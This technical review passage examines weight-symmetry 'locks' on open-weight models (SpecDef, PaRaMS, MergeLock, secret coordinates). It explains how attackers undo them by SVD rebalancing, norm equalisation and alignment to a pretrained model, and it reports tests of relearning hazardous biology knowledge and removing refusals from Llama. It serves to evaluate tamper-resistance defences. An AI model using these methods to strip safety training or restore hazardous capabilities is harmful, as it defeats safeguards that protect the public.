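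The new pair should train well because it satisfies W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, a strong form of balance. Zhao and colleagues report that several convergence proofs for deep linear networks assume that the difference between these two matrices is small or zero. They also explain that this difference stays constant when a linear network trains in infinitely small steps, so gradient descent with very small steps would not undo the lock by itself. The algebra guarantees only that the outputs stay the same and that A is removed, not that a language model fine-tunes as fast from SVD factors as from its original ones.

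The attacker has to choose a canonical form that suits the architecture. For the value and output matrices of an attention head, the SVD works as described, and if several heads share one value matrix, the attacker can stack their output matrices and factor them together. For queries and keys under RoPE, new factors from an SVD would generally not commute with the position-dependent rotations, so they would change the outputs. But RoPE also limits the defender to scaling and rotating each two-dimensional plane, so the attacker equalises the query and key norms plane by plane. The remaining rotation doesn't slow plain gradient descent.

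The SVD takes more computation than norm balancing, but still very little. For a head with 128 coordinates in a model of width 4,096, the attacker can first reduce the problem to a 128 × 128 matrix, and the whole calculation takes roughly a billion operations. Repeating it for every head in a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers of 32 such heads would take about as much arithmetic as training the model on twenty tokens.

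### Why optimisers don't rebalance for themselves

An attacker can't skip this step by switching to another standard optimiser, because rescaling affects all of them. When the defender makes a matrix c times larger, its gradients become c times smaller, but it needs steps c times larger. Gradient descent takes smaller steps instead, while Adam and Lion keep them about the same size. So does Shampoo, which adjusts each matrix's update using its past gradients.

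The theorem by Kim behind this covers optimisers that update each matrix from its own gradients and whose steps stay bounded as the gradients approach zero. If Ψ(x) is the step for a gradient history x, treating both copies alike requires

Ψ(x/c) = cΨ(x)

for every c, or equivalently Ψ(x) = Ψ(x/c)/c. As c grows, Ψ(x/c) stays bounded and the division by c drives the right-hand side to zero. So Ψ(x) must be zero, and the optimiser never learns anything.

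Kim also works out the AdamW settings that would make a rescaled copy train the same way as the original. Each weight's learning rate would have to be multiplied by that weight's scaling factor, and its ε and weight decay divided by it. An attacker who knows the factors well enough to choose these settings could simply scale the weights back.

### Rebalancing real models

Kim studied training stability, not locks, but a symmetry defender could make the same edits as in the experiments. Kim's proposed remedy, SAGGS (Symmetry-Aware Gradient Geometry Stabilization), equalises the norms of each pair at regular intervals during training. A soft version makes only part of the correction each time, by default replacing the ratio of the two norms with its square root.

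The main test here is the restart experiment from the previous section, in which Kim discarded the optimiser's memory of past gradients and resumed training from original and rescaled weights. The text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Kim also applied hard or soft rebalancing to two further rescaled copies.

Without rebalancing, the edited copy finished 3.78 perplexity points worse than the untouched one on average, and was worse with all seven random seeds. With rebalancing, the gap was 0.01 for either version. The edit had pushed some query and key norms apart by a factor of roughly 10,000, and AdamW by itself had reduced that only to about 460 by the end of training.

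Discarding the optimiser's memory makes the test more relevant to open-weight models, since people who download one usually get only the weights. But the copies continued training on the same text, so the test measures resumed pretraining rather than adaptation to a new task. Kim came closer to testing adaptation by fine-tuning both the released GPT-2 774M and a copy with rescaled queries and keys. Rebalancing both before training made the two runs identical. Without rebalancing, the edited copy's top prediction after 200 updates differed from that of the rebalanced runs at 7.3 per cent of held-out text positions.

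The uniqueness proof implies that the runs should be identical. Once the attacker balances a locked model, its weights match those of a balanced copy of the original, apart from rounding, so no part of the lock remains to slow training. Balancing an ordinary model made almost no difference in most of the tests.

| Test | Unedited | Edited | Edited and rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101M, AdamW, queries and keys edited before training | 22.88 | 23.28 | 22.90 |
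| 31M, AdamW, all pairs edited before training | 20.83 | 21.58 | 20.80 |
| 101M, Lion, all pairs edited before training | 24.15 | 58.32 | 23.86 |
| 51M with 48 layers, AdamW, queries and keys edited before training | 30.34 | 150.58 | 30.35 |
| 123.8M, AdamW, all pairs edited at the restart | 20.84 | 24.62 | 20.85 |

The numbers are perplexities and are comparable only within a row. The 31M and Lion tests used soft rebalancing. In the 48-layer test, which used only two seeds, the rebalanced runs also trained with a small penalty on unequal norms.

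The exception was Lion with repeated hard rebalancing. On an unedited model, this raised the average perplexity over three seeds to about 30, with large differences between seeds. Rescaling Lion's stored gradients along with the weights brought the average back to 24.14. An attacker who rebalances once, before the optimiser has stored anything, avoids this problem.

### Rounding, activations and normalisation

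A lock that only rescales weights, even by extreme factors, is unlikely to leave the attacker with weights damaged by rounding, because floating-point formats keep about the same relative precision over a wide range of sizes. Scaling by a power of two causes no rounding at all unless a number leaves that range. In the 48-layer test, the factors reached 1.3 million, and rebalancing still worked.

Rounding errors matter more when A mixes channels, but they mainly hurt the defender. In the example where A adds 100 times one channel to another, the product is correct only because a 200 cancels a −200. If rounding turned the 100 in the first factor into 100.2, the product would gain a stray entry of 0.4 next to its 4 and 1. That error would already be in the published model and would affect everyone who ran it. An attacker who multiplies the stored factors in high precision recovers the function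 as published, including its rounding errors, and adds almost no further error.

With a ReLU between two weight matrices, as in W₂ReLU(W₁x), the network doesn't compute the product W₂W₁, so an attacker who factored that product again would change the outputs. But the ReLU also limits the defender to rescaling and reordering hidden units, and the attacker can undo the rescaling by balancing the norms of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

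A defender could try transformations that almost preserve the function, such as rescaling a GELU layer. Kim found that gradient norms after this rescaling differed from the exact rule by up to about 20 per cent, compared with at most about 0.02 per cent for true symmetries in the same tests. An approximate symmetry might be harder to reverse exactly, but it loses the advantage of true symmetries, which preserve the model's quality perfectly.

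The normalisation layers before the attention and feed-forward blocks don't help the attacker or the defender, because they act on a block's input and don't change the matrix pairs inside it. Normalising the queries and keys makes the attack slightly harder, because the defender can then enlarge a query matrix alone, and the attacker has no partner matrix to compare it with. The attacker has to pick a reasonable norm, perhaps by looking at a similar unlocked model, or try a few values, but this is only one number per matrix.

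### Symmetries that nobody has found

These attacks cover the known symmetries, but there may be others. Zhao and colleagues survey proofs that no others exist for certain networks. In feed-forward tanh networks, under known conditions, sign flips and reorderings are the only changes that preserve the function. In two-layer ReLU networks, rescaling and reordering are the only ones, provided no two units switch on at the same boundary.

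Deeper ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, which are missing from the usual list. Even a single unit can have equivalent settings that the list doesn't cover. ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0 outputs zero for both b = 0 and b = −1, yet no rescaling turns one setting into the other. In experiments cited in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, networks with hidden symmetries became less common as width increased and more common as depth increased. Zhao and colleagues add that most research has looked at neighbouring layers, so symmetries acting across several layers or repeated blocks may have been missed.

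To make a good lock, a new symmetry would have to slow training and be hard to undo, even for an attacker who knows the symmetry. A huge number of equivalent weight settings isn't enough, because reordering hidden units also provides that, yet it doesn't slow training, and an attacker could undo it by sorting the units by norm.

The attacker doesn't need a canonical form, because any equivalent weights that train well are enough. Someone who knows the symmetry can search for such weights by optimisation. Zhao and colleagues describe "teleportation" methods that search equivalent weights for a point from which training is faster, although researchers have tried them only on simple image classification. A symmetry that also defeated this kind of search could support a real lock. Sakamoto and colleagues' argument doesn't rule one out, because it is based on the simple patterns known so far.

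### Optimisers that ignore the parametrisation

Against such a symmetry, an attacker could turn to natural gradient descent, which measures a step by its effect on the model's outputs instead of its length in weight space:

θ ← θ − ηF⁻¹∇L

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how small changes to the weights alter the model's output distribution. For the two-weight model with output w₂w₁ = 1 and target 1.1, a full step adds 0.1·w₂/(w₁² + w₂²) to w₁ and 0.1·w₁/(w₁² + w₂²) to w₂. F has no ordinary inverse here, so this is the smallest weight change with the required first-order effect. The step moves the output to 1.1025 with the original weights and to 1.1000 with the locked ones. Plain gradient descent, at the learning rate that suited the original, moved the locked copy's output to 201.

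The values 1.1025 and 1.1000 differ slightly because the step has a finite size. Zhao and colleagues note that natural gradient descent is therefore not fully invariant in practice, though following its path more accurately reduces the error.

The size of F is the larger obstacle. F has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries, or about 4 exabytes at 32 bits each. Programs can approximate F, or solve for the step without storing it, but that usually takes extra computation at every update. Methods that handle each matrix separately need less memory and computation, but they may lose the invariance, as Shampoo does.

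Ignoring one particular symmetry is easier. Path-SGD, which Zhao and colleagues describe, is unaffected by rescaling in ReLU networks because it sizes each weight's step using products of the other weights along every path through that weight. Kim gives a simpler rule for a pair of matrices, which multiplies each matrix's gradient by the squared norm of its partner's gradient. If the defender multiplies one matrix by c and divides its partner by c, the first matrix's gradient is divided by c and the squared norm of its partner's gradient is multiplied by c², so the first matrix's step grows by c, in proportion to the matrix. Kim uses the rule only to show where the theorem stops applying. The rule's steps shrink with the cube of the gradients, which would make training very slow near a minimum.

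For the known symmetries, rebalancing takes less compute than any of these methods. If a defender found a symmetry that nobody could rebalance, the extra compute needed for a natural-gradient method would limit κ. For example, if each update took ten times as much compute as an ordinary one and fine-tuning needed the usual number of updates, the lock could increase the attacker's compute by a factor of ten at most.

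## Secret basis changes against merging and small edits

An attacker who plans to fine-tune a model can undo a symmetry lock first, but the lock might still stop people who do little or no training. Some of them merge open-weight models by averaging their weights, and others adjust only a few parameters. Both methods depend on the coordinates in which the developer published the weights.

### Why merging needs matching coordinates

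Model merging combines several fine-tuned models into one by arithmetic on their weights. In the common method called task arithmetic, all the models start from the same pretrained weights θ_pre. Subtracting these from a fine-tuned model θᵢ gives its task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_pre, and the merged model is

θ_merged = θ_pre + α(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

where α sets the strength. With two models and α = ½, this is their plain average. Basic merging needs no training and no data, and Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, put the number of merged models on the sharing site Hugging Face at nearly 30,000. They worry about free-riders. A company may publish a specialised model to show what it can do, and someone else may ignore the licence and merge it into a product.

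Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. But fine-tuning moves weights only slightly, so the loss tends to stay low all along the straight line between models fine-tuned from the same starting point. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the shared starting point the most important factor in this.

A symmetry can take a model out of that valley without changing its outputs. In the two-weight example, averaging two copies with weights 1 and 1 gives an output of 1. If one copy has the locked weights 0.01 and 100 instead, the averaged weights are 0.505 and 50.5, and the output is about 25.5. Even reordering hidden units, which doesn't hinder fine-tuning, damages the merged model, because each unit is then averaged with an unrelated one.

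### Two locks against merging

PaRaMS, a defence by Wei, Yu and Sakuma, reorders the hidden units of each feed-forward layer to move the weights as far as possible from the pretrained ones. In each attention head, it multiplies every query coordinate by a random factor and divides the matching key coordinate by the same factor. It scales the value and output matrices in the same way.

Most tests of PaRaMS used image classifiers. Without protection, a merge of a model that recognises cars with one that recognises scenes in aerial images scored 70.3 per cent on cars and 94.2 per cent on scenes. With PaRaMS applied to the car model, the scores fell to 0.5 and 2.1 per cent, so the free-rider also lost accuracy on their own task, recognising scenes. On the language model Llama 2, PaRaMS reduced accuracy at classifying emotions after a merge from 97.6 to 21.4 per cent.

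MergeLock, from *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2025; not the team behind the hidden mask), changes only the attention weights, which allow more freedom than the feed-forward layers. For each head, it draws one random invertible matrix for the query-key pair and another for the value-output pair. Each is the product of a random matrix, a matrix that reorders the coordinates and one that scales them. The developer can give these matrices to trusted users, who can then restore the original weights.

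Fine-tuning alone moved a scene classifier's query and key matrices an average Frobenius distance of 0.3 from the pretrained ones. PaRaMS raised this distance to 20.1 and MergeLock raised it to 270.3. When Wang and colleagues merged the classifier with each of seven other models, the average accuracy was 78.1 per cent without protection, 5.9 per cent with PaRaMS and 3.8 per cent with MergeLock.

The classifiers in these tests don't use RoPE. Most current language models do, and in them RoPE would restrict the query-key part of MergeLock but not the value-output part.

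### How the pretrained model gives the change away

Wei and colleagues also attacked their own defence, assuming a free-rider who knows how PaRaMS works and has the public pretrained model. The free-rider looks for the order of hidden units that brings the weights closest to the pretrained ones, then estimates the scaling factors by least squares. In a merge of seven models, accuracy was 84.1 per cent without protection, 7.1 with PaRaMS and 80.3 after this attack.

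Wei and colleagues responded by setting a random tenth of the locked weights to zero, which makes the fit harder. The attacked merge then reached only 64.4 per cent accuracy, but the protected model's accuracy also fell, from 97.5 to 96.3 per cent. The free-rider could still use the locked model to label new data, fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on those labels, and merge that copy. The resulting merge reached 82.3 per cent, though Wei and colleagues consider this attack impractical because it takes more resources than fine-tuning a new model.

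Wang and colleagues confirmed the weakness of PaRaMS. In their scene-recognition test, alignment raised the average accuracy from 5.9 to 77.8 per cent, almost the 78.1 per cent reached without protection. Against MergeLock, they looked for the rotation that best aligned the locked model with an unlocked one, and accuracy rose only from 3.8 to 5.4 per cent. This was a weak test because MergeLock stretches the coordinates as well as rotating them, and a rotation cannot undo a stretch.

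An attacker who knows the method would search all invertible matrices, as Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*. A locked attention matrix has the form (W_pre + τ)A, where A is the secret matrix and the task vector τ is typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than W_pre. The attacker therefore treats the locked matrix as a disguised copy of W_pre and finds the matrix T that minimises

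‖W_locked T − W_pre‖²

Least squares gives a formula for T that requires no training. T is close to A⁻¹, so W_locked T is close to the original fine-tuned matrix.

The fit doesn't erase the fine-tuning, because T has far fewer free parameters than the matrix has entries. Suppose three weights for one coordinate were 1, 2 and 2 before fine-tuning and 1.1, 2 and 1.9 after, and the defender then multiplied them by 100. The single factor that brings 110, 200 and 190 closest to 1, 2 and 2 is about 0.01009. Applying it gives 1.11, 2.02 and 1.92, much nearer to the fine-tuned weights than to the pretrained ones.

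For reordered feed-forward layers, the attacker matches each hidden unit with the pretrained unit whose weights point in the most similar direction. The same procedure works whichever defence the developer used, and the attacker doesn't need to know whether there is one. Guo and colleagues merged models by task arithmetic and measured accuracy on the protected task, averaged over eight image datasets. Without any defence, accuracy was 67.2 per cent.

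| Defence | Merged without the attack | Merged after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | 5.5 | 66.4 |
| PaRaMS with random weights set to zero | 5.5 | 65.0 |
| MergeLock | 5.1 | 66.4 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3 | 60.8 |

MergeBarrier combines rotations in the attention layers with approximate activation functions, so it isn't a pure symmetry.

Guo and colleagues also prove that the error in a recovered attention matrix is never larger than the task vector. This guarantee is weak, because an attacker could satisfy it by returning the pretrained weights, which would lose everything fine-tuning added. Geometrically, the error should be much smaller. If the attacker fits each head separately, the fit loses only the part of the task vector that lies in the space spanned by the head's columns. For a head with 64 coordinates in a model of width 768, that is about a twelfth of the task vector's squared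 size, assuming the task vector has no preferred direction.

For merging, these results support the general objection that Sakamoto and colleagues raise against symmetry locks. The SVD from the previous section would also remove A, but merging requires the coordinates that the other models use, so aligning with the pretrained model is more direct. Hiding that model would be hard. Merging works only between models with a common ancestor, so a free-rider who lacks the ancestor could probably align with another of its descendants, which has nearly the same weights.

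### Giving up exact symmetry

Some newer defences change what the model has learned as well as its coordinates. Guo and colleagues propose adding a loss term during fine-tuning that pushes the attention weights away from their pretrained values, and report that it defeats their attack with negligible quality loss. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) proposes perturbing the weights, which slightly lowers accuracy. In its comparison, merging lowered accuracy by an average of 52.1 points with this defence and 30.8 points with PaRaMS.

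Exact symmetries also fail when a developer publishes only an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small update ΔW = BCᵀ, where B and C are thin matrices. A secret transformation cancels only if the developer applies it to all of W₀ + ΔW, but W₀ is already public in its ordinary coordinates.

*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts both locks to this case. Its two versions of MergeLock reduced the unmerged model's accuracy from 88.1 per cent to 6.3 and 4.2 per cent. PaRaMS kept the model working but hardly affected merging. Merging usually scales each update up or down, so the paper's alternative, TRAP², trains the update to work at full strength and fail at any other. When one of eight adapters merged by task arithmetic was protected, accuracy on its task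 fell from 48.3 to 23.1 per cent.

### Publishing in secret coordinates

*Secret Coordinates*, Choi's 2026 student report for an MIT course, extends the idea from merging to other edits that need little compute. The developer generates a secret key, derives a symmetry from it and publishes the transformed weights. Someone with the key can return to the original coordinates, make an edit there and transform the result back. Everyone else can run the same model but has to edit it in unfamiliar coordinates.

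Choi defines security through an "edit-forgery game". A challenger picks a model and a key, publishes the transformed weights and sets an editing task. The adversary, who doesn't have the key, chooses an edit from a named family within a fixed budget, and wins if the edited model scores above a threshold. The measure of protection is the ratio

(cost of the cheapest successful edit in that family without the key) / (cost of the cheapest successful edit with the key)

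This quantity is narrower than κ, which covers any method the attacker might use. A release can have a high ratio against one family of edits without having one against another.

The report describes three levels of attacker. An L0 attacker runs standard tools without knowing that the coordinates have changed. An L1 attacker knows how the release works but lacks the key, and compensates with larger adapters or more training. An L2 attacker tries to recover the original coordinates, for example by aligning the weights with a public reference model. The attack by Guo and colleagues is an L2 attack.

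A developer could deny L2 attackers a reference by publishing a new base model only in secret coordinates. That wouldn't prevent merging, though, because every model fine-tuned from it would share those coordinates.

### How much of a small edit survives a rotation

Choi's main theorem concerns a linear network W₂W₁x with d hidden features. The intended edit multiplies each feature by its own factor, giving W₂(I + D)W₁x, where D is diagonal. The defender publishes RW₁ and W₂Rᵀ, where R is a random rotation or reflection. In these coordinates, the same edit is RDRᵀ, whose entries are usually all non-zero.

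An attacker who can change only the diagonal does best by copying the diagonal of RDRᵀ and leaving out the rest. The theorem assumes that D is trace-free, meaning that its diagonal entries sum to zero. On average, the diagonal then holds only this share of the edit, measured by squared entries:

2/(d + 2)

For d = 1,000, the share is about 0.2 per cent. With two features, it is a half on average, but it varies with the rotation. For example, rotating D = diag(1, −1) by 45 degrees leaves only zeros on the diagonal.

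To prove this, write s₁, …, s_d for the diagonal entries of D. Each diagonal entry of RDRᵀ is an average of these numbers, weighted by the squared entries of one row of R. For a random row, the expected square of that average is

(3Σsₐ² + Σ_{a≠b} sₐs_b) / (d(d + 2))

Because the entries sum to zero, the second sum equals −Σsₐ², which leaves 2Σsₐ²/(d(d + 2)). Adding up the d diagonal entries gives the result.

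If the entries don't sum to zero, D has a part that scales every feature equally, and no rotation changes that part. This part is often small. When the edit switches off one feature out of 1,000, for example, the equal scaling raises the surviving share only from about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent.

Choi makes a similar prediction for edits confined to blocks, such as attention heads. If the hidden space has H equal blocks, a block-local edit can change only 1/H of the full matrix's entries. After a rotation that mixes all the blocks, about 1/H of the edit should remain inside them, or 3 per cent for 32 heads. This is an estimate from counting dimensions, not a theorem, but it agreed with Choi's calculations on random rotations.

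The defender can't use all these rotations in a real transformer. Different heads have different attention patterns, so the known exact symmetries don't mix them, as Choi acknowledges. A change of basis inside a head leaves a head-local edit in that head, so the 1/H prediction doesn't apply. In feed-forward layers, the defender can only reorder or rescale hidden units, and a diagonal edit stays diagonal after either. The theorem applies most directly to the value vectors, where the share for a head with 128 coordinates would be about 1.5 per cent.

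A diagonal adapter that can't reproduce one particular edit may still learn the task, because training can use any factors that lower the loss, and the rotated coordinates may contain other good ones. Choi's experiments don't test this possibility because they use a fixed target edit in simplified linear settings.

### Hiding locality without raising rank

A rotation can spread an edit over a whole matrix, but it can't make the edit more complex in the sense that matters for LoRA. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, and a LoRA update whose thin matrices have r columns can represent any change of rank r or less. If M and N are the invertible matrices of a change of basis, then

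M(BCᵀ)N = (MB)(NᵀC)ᵀ

The transformed update is also a product of two thin matrices of the same size, so an attacker who could make an edit with rank 8 before the lock can still make it with rank 8 afterwards, without knowing the key.

The lock can still make the edit larger. To switch off 8 features out of 1,000, someone with the key changes 8 numbers, while someone without it needs a rank-8 update, which contains 16,000. The update has 2,000 times as many parameters, but the difference in GPU-hours is much smaller because most of the compute for training either adapter goes into running the large model forwards and backwards. A pure rotation therefore leaves κ close to 1.

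| Method | What it changes | With a secret change of basis |
|---|---|---|
| Merging and task arithmetic | Adds related models weight by weight | Fails until the attacker aligns the coordinates |
| IA³ | Multiplies keys, values and feed-forward units by learned factors | Harder to reproduce a given edit where the key mixes coordinates, mainly in the values |
| Sparse neuron edits | Alters a few hidden units | In feed-forward layers, the attacker has to find the units again |
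| Head-local adapters | Alter one attention head | Obstructed only if the key mixes heads |
| LoRA | Adds a low-rank update | Works at the same rank |
| Full fine-tuning | Changes every weight | Works |
| Prompting and distillation | Use the model's inputs and outputs | Unaffected |

Choi adds that with a badly conditioned change of basis, the attacker can still represent the edit but may need more tuning or more steps to reach it, unless they rebalance the weights first.

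## Spectral deformation and the cost of undoing it

A symmetry lock can slow full fine-tuning only if it stretches some directions far more than others, which SpecDef is designed to do. In their 2025 workshop paper, Rosati and colleagues did this with an iterative algorithm. In their longer February 2026 paper, they give a construction that the defender runs once before release, test it on language and image models, and work out how much effort an attacker needs to undo it.

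### One matrix becomes two

To lock a weight matrix θ, the defender computes its SVD, θ = UΣVᵀ, and multiplies the largest singular values by a large number α. Most of the language-model tests use the top 25. If Σ̃ stands for the changed singular values, the defender publishes two matrices in place of θ:

θ′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ, S = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ

The network applies θ′ and then the compensating matrix S, with no activation between them. S shrinks exactly the directions that θ′ enlarges, so Sθ′ = θ and the outputs stay the same. For example, if θ = diag(4, 1) and the defender multiplies its larger singular value by 1,000, then θ′ = diag(4000, 1), S = diag(0.001, 1), and Sθ′ = diag(4, 1).

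This is equivalent to inserting an identity matrix after θ and changing the basis between the two. The 2026 version is therefore an exact symmetry, although Sakamoto and colleagues class the 2025 version as a penalty. Their objection to penalties doesn't apply here, because the defender computes the badly shaped weights from the SVD rather than by gradient descent. The calculation takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters.

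With ReLU, the defender could sometimes fold S into a neighbouring layer. Most current models use activations that don't scale the way ReLU does, so the extra matrix has to stay, and locking every layer can double the size of the model. Rosati and colleagues usually locked five matrices, drawn at random from the feed-forward gate, attention value and attention output matrices. When they locked one matrix at a time, the value and output matrices gave strong protection at all three depths they tried, but the feed-forward up matrix gave little in the middle and late layers.

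### Where the extra curvature sits

The case for SpecDef starts from a link between a network's weights and its Hessian, which divides into blocks, one for each pair of weight matrices. In a three-layer network, the block for the first and third layers describes how a change in one alters the effect of a change in the other. The signal between them passes through the second layer, so that layer's weight matrix is a factor in the block.

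Theorem 3 assumes that some block has the form ABC, where B is a weight matrix and A and C collect everything else, such as the inputs and the slopes of the activations. It then gives a lower limit for the Hessian's largest singular value:

σ₁(H) ≥ σ_r(A) · σ₁(B) · σ_q(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value and σ_r its r-th largest, and r and q can be chosen to maximize the limit. The angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how well the directions that one matrix stretches line up with those its neighbour acts on. If the other factors stay the same, a defender who makes σ₁(B) a thousand times larger raises the limit a thousandfold, unless the directions are perpendicular, in which case the limit is zero and guarantees nothing.

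Rosati and colleagues checked this on ReLU networks four units wide, small enough that the whole Hessian can be computed. When the middle matrix's largest singular value was raised from 1 to 1,000, the Hessian's largest singular value rose from about 1.5 to 580 on average, and the limit rose from 0.3 to 309.

Applying the theorem to SpecDef takes some care, because S is meant to cancel the stretch. Consider a chain of four weights with output p·s·b·w, where all four are initially 1. The defender locks b with α = 1,000, which raises b to 1,000 and lowers the compensating weight s to 0.001. The second derivative of the output with respect to p and w is sb, which is still 1, but the second derivative with respect to s and w is pb, which has risen to 1,000.

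The published proof that SpecDef raises the curvature uses the block for p and w, where α cancels. The numerical check used the block for s and w, which does grow with α. The conclusion therefore holds, but only if the attacker trains the compensating matrix S. An attacker who keeps every S fixed would get the original gradients in all layers outside the locked pairs, apart from rounding. Rosati and colleagues do not report this attack.

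The theorem also concerns the curvature of the network's output, while training depends on the curvature of the loss. The two are related by

∇²L = (curvature of the loss in the output, carried back to the weights) + (slope of the loss) × (curvature of the output)

The second term shrinks as the model fits its data, so the guarantee is strongest early in training. In the example, though, the lock also increases the first term. With a squared-error loss, it raises the curvature along s, which is 2(pbw)², from 2 to 2 million.

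### Enough steps or necessary steps

Rosati and colleagues claim that SpecDef can "provably" slow training. They get from curvature to speed through two textbook results about L, a number at least as large as the loss's curvature anywhere. For plain gradient descent, the number of steps N needed to bring the gradient below ε satisfies

N ≥ (L‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

where θ₀ holds the starting weights and θ* a point where the gradient vanishes. For Nesterov's accelerated method on a convex loss, the corresponding condition for coming within ε of the lowest loss is

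N ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

The derivation in the paper's appendix shows how many steps are sufficient, although the paper calls the results lower bounds and writes the inequalities that way. It shows that after N steps the smallest gradient so far is at most L‖θ₀ − θ*‖/√N, then solves for the N that brings this bound below ε. Training may reach a gradient that small much sooner, so a larger L weakens the guarantee without showing that training takes longer.

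If a quadratic loss has curvature L in every direction, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L reaches the minimum in one step, whether L is 1 or a million. The locked two-weight model from earlier also fitted its target in one step once the attacker lowered the learning rate. Nesterov's method is optimal in the sense that no gradient method does better on the hardest functions with a given L, but nobody has shown that the loss of a locked language model is one of those functions.

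So the proof shows that curvature rises, but it doesn't show that training slows. Higher curvature can slow training through the stability limit, which forces an attacker using plain gradient descent to lower the learning rate. The lower rate slows progress along the directions SpecDef didn't stretch, and training suffers if the new task depends on them.

In a test on networks with layers six units wide, the number of steps rose with the size of the singular values. The test used a learning rate of 0.1 divided by the measured curvature, so some of that slowdown resulted from the test's design.

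### Relearning on Llama

In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues tested whether a language model can relearn hazardous biological knowledge that its developers had removed. They fine-tuned all the weights of an unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,020 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark for such knowledge, using AdamW with six questions per step. They stopped a run when the model answered more than 60 per cent of 255 held-out questions correctly, when its perplexity on ordinary text doubled, which they counted as divergence, or after 510 steps. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

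| Learning rate | Unlocked | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 120 steps, 62% correct | 176 steps, 42%; some runs diverged | 13 steps, 20%; all diverged |
| 0.000005 | 33 steps, 64% | 26 steps, 28%; all diverged | 10 steps, 22%; all diverged |
| 0.000008 | 26 steps, 64% | 20 steps, 27%; all diverged | 10 steps, 22%; all diverged |
| 0.00001 | 26 steps, 66% | 16 steps, 24%; all diverged | 10 steps, 22%; all diverged |
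| 0.00003 | 33 steps, 65% | 10 steps, 22%; all diverged | 10 steps, 19%; all diverged |

Rosati and colleagues count divergence as a success for the defender, following the argument in *Self-Destructing Models* that an attacker wants a useful model and gains nothing from a broken one. This is reasonable for a single run, but it makes the results hard to convert into κ, because most of the locked runs failed. They also failed quickly, so trying all five learning rates at α = 10,000 takes about 53 steps in total, fewer than one successful run on the unlocked model at the lowest rate.

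A separate test, which varied the number of singular values stretched, comes closer to measuring a slowdown. At the lowest learning rate and α = 10,000, no run on ordinary Llama diverged, and the average run lasted between 325 and 400 steps. The unlocked model took 93 steps in a comparable test. The locked runs' average accuracy stayed just below 60 per cent, so some of them probably reached the step limit without succeeding.

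Removing refusals was harder to prevent. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset until a classifier judged more than 60 per cent of its replies harmful. At α = 10,000, some runs did not diverge at four of the five learning rates, and all of these must have passed the 60 per cent mark. At the lowest rate, at least one passed it within 20 steps, whereas the unlocked model needed about 293. When they repeated the test with newly drawn layers, all runs at α = 10,000 diverged. In the main series, only α = 1,000,000 made every run diverge at every rate.

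Results with adapters were similar. On GPT-OSS-20B, LoRA training at a learning rate of 0.0001 took 580 steps to pass the same mark. With α = 1,000, at least one run passed it within about 20 steps without diverging. With α = 10,000, the runs at all three learning rates diverged.

The lock hardly affects what the model can do. Even with α at a billion, scores on five benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and commonsense reasoning, changed by at most one point, and perplexity by 0.02. This is expected of an exact symmetry, as long as the arithmetic is precise. But with α at a million, an error of one part in a million in S can change the output by as much as the original signal in that direction. Rosati and colleagues report that quantising the locked model destroys it, and count this as a failed attack. This fragility would also inconvenience ordinary users, many of whom quantise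 models to run them on cheaper hardware.

### Why AdamW speeds up and then breaks

The lock sped up fine-tuning instead of slowing it, cutting 580 steps to 20. This happened because AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, while SpecDef multiplies the effect of moving the weights in S.

Suppose a layer's output lies along one stretched direction and has length ℓ. In the locked model, θ′ passes S a vector of length αℓ. AdamW's first step changes every entry of S by about η. If the layer has d outputs, the direction is spread evenly over them, and the training signal comes from a single token, the layer's output changes by about

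ηαd · ℓ

For d = 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.000001, this is 0.4 per cent of the original output if α = 1 and 4 per cent if α = 10. At α = 10,000 it is 41 times the original output, enough to wreck the model. These figures are somewhat high because the effects of different tokens in a batch partly cancel. The relearning runs also began with smaller steps (warm-up), but the first ten still added up to about one full step.

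A small α therefore works like a higher learning rate in a few directions. When Rosati and colleagues set α = 10 in 20 layers of an ordinary Llama model, relearning took 20 steps instead of 100. They also use this method to attack earlier defences, and say that small values of α were never meant to protect a model.

Adam coped better with the uniform rescaling described earlier partly because the factor there was only 100. That test also let training continue after a bad start, whereas the Llama runs ended as soon as perplexity doubled. The shape of the stretch matters too. Adam cancels a uniform rescaling because it affects every gradient in a matrix equally, whereas SpecDef stretches a few directions that each involve almost every weight in the matrix. The gradient of each entry of S is then mostly about those directions, and dividing by its size suppresses whatever the entry could have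 learned about the others. (The weight decay that distinguishes AdamW from Adam is far too small at these learning rates to matter.)

### Lower learning rates on an image model

If the steps are too large, an attacker can lower the learning rate. The Llama tests didn't go below 0.000001, because the unlocked model learned too little at lower rates to finish within 510 steps. But each step has a larger effect on a locked model, so it may learn well at a rate that would leave the unlocked model almost unchanged.

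An experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, suggests that this does happen. Rosati and colleagues started from a version that had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh and locked all 48 query, key and value matrices in its cross-attention layers, which connect the text prompt to the image. They then trained LoRA adapters on 20 Van Gogh-style pictures for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The table shows how much less similar the resulting images were to the target style than an unlocked model's images after training, as a percentage measured with DINO, an image-comparison model. Zero means no protection.

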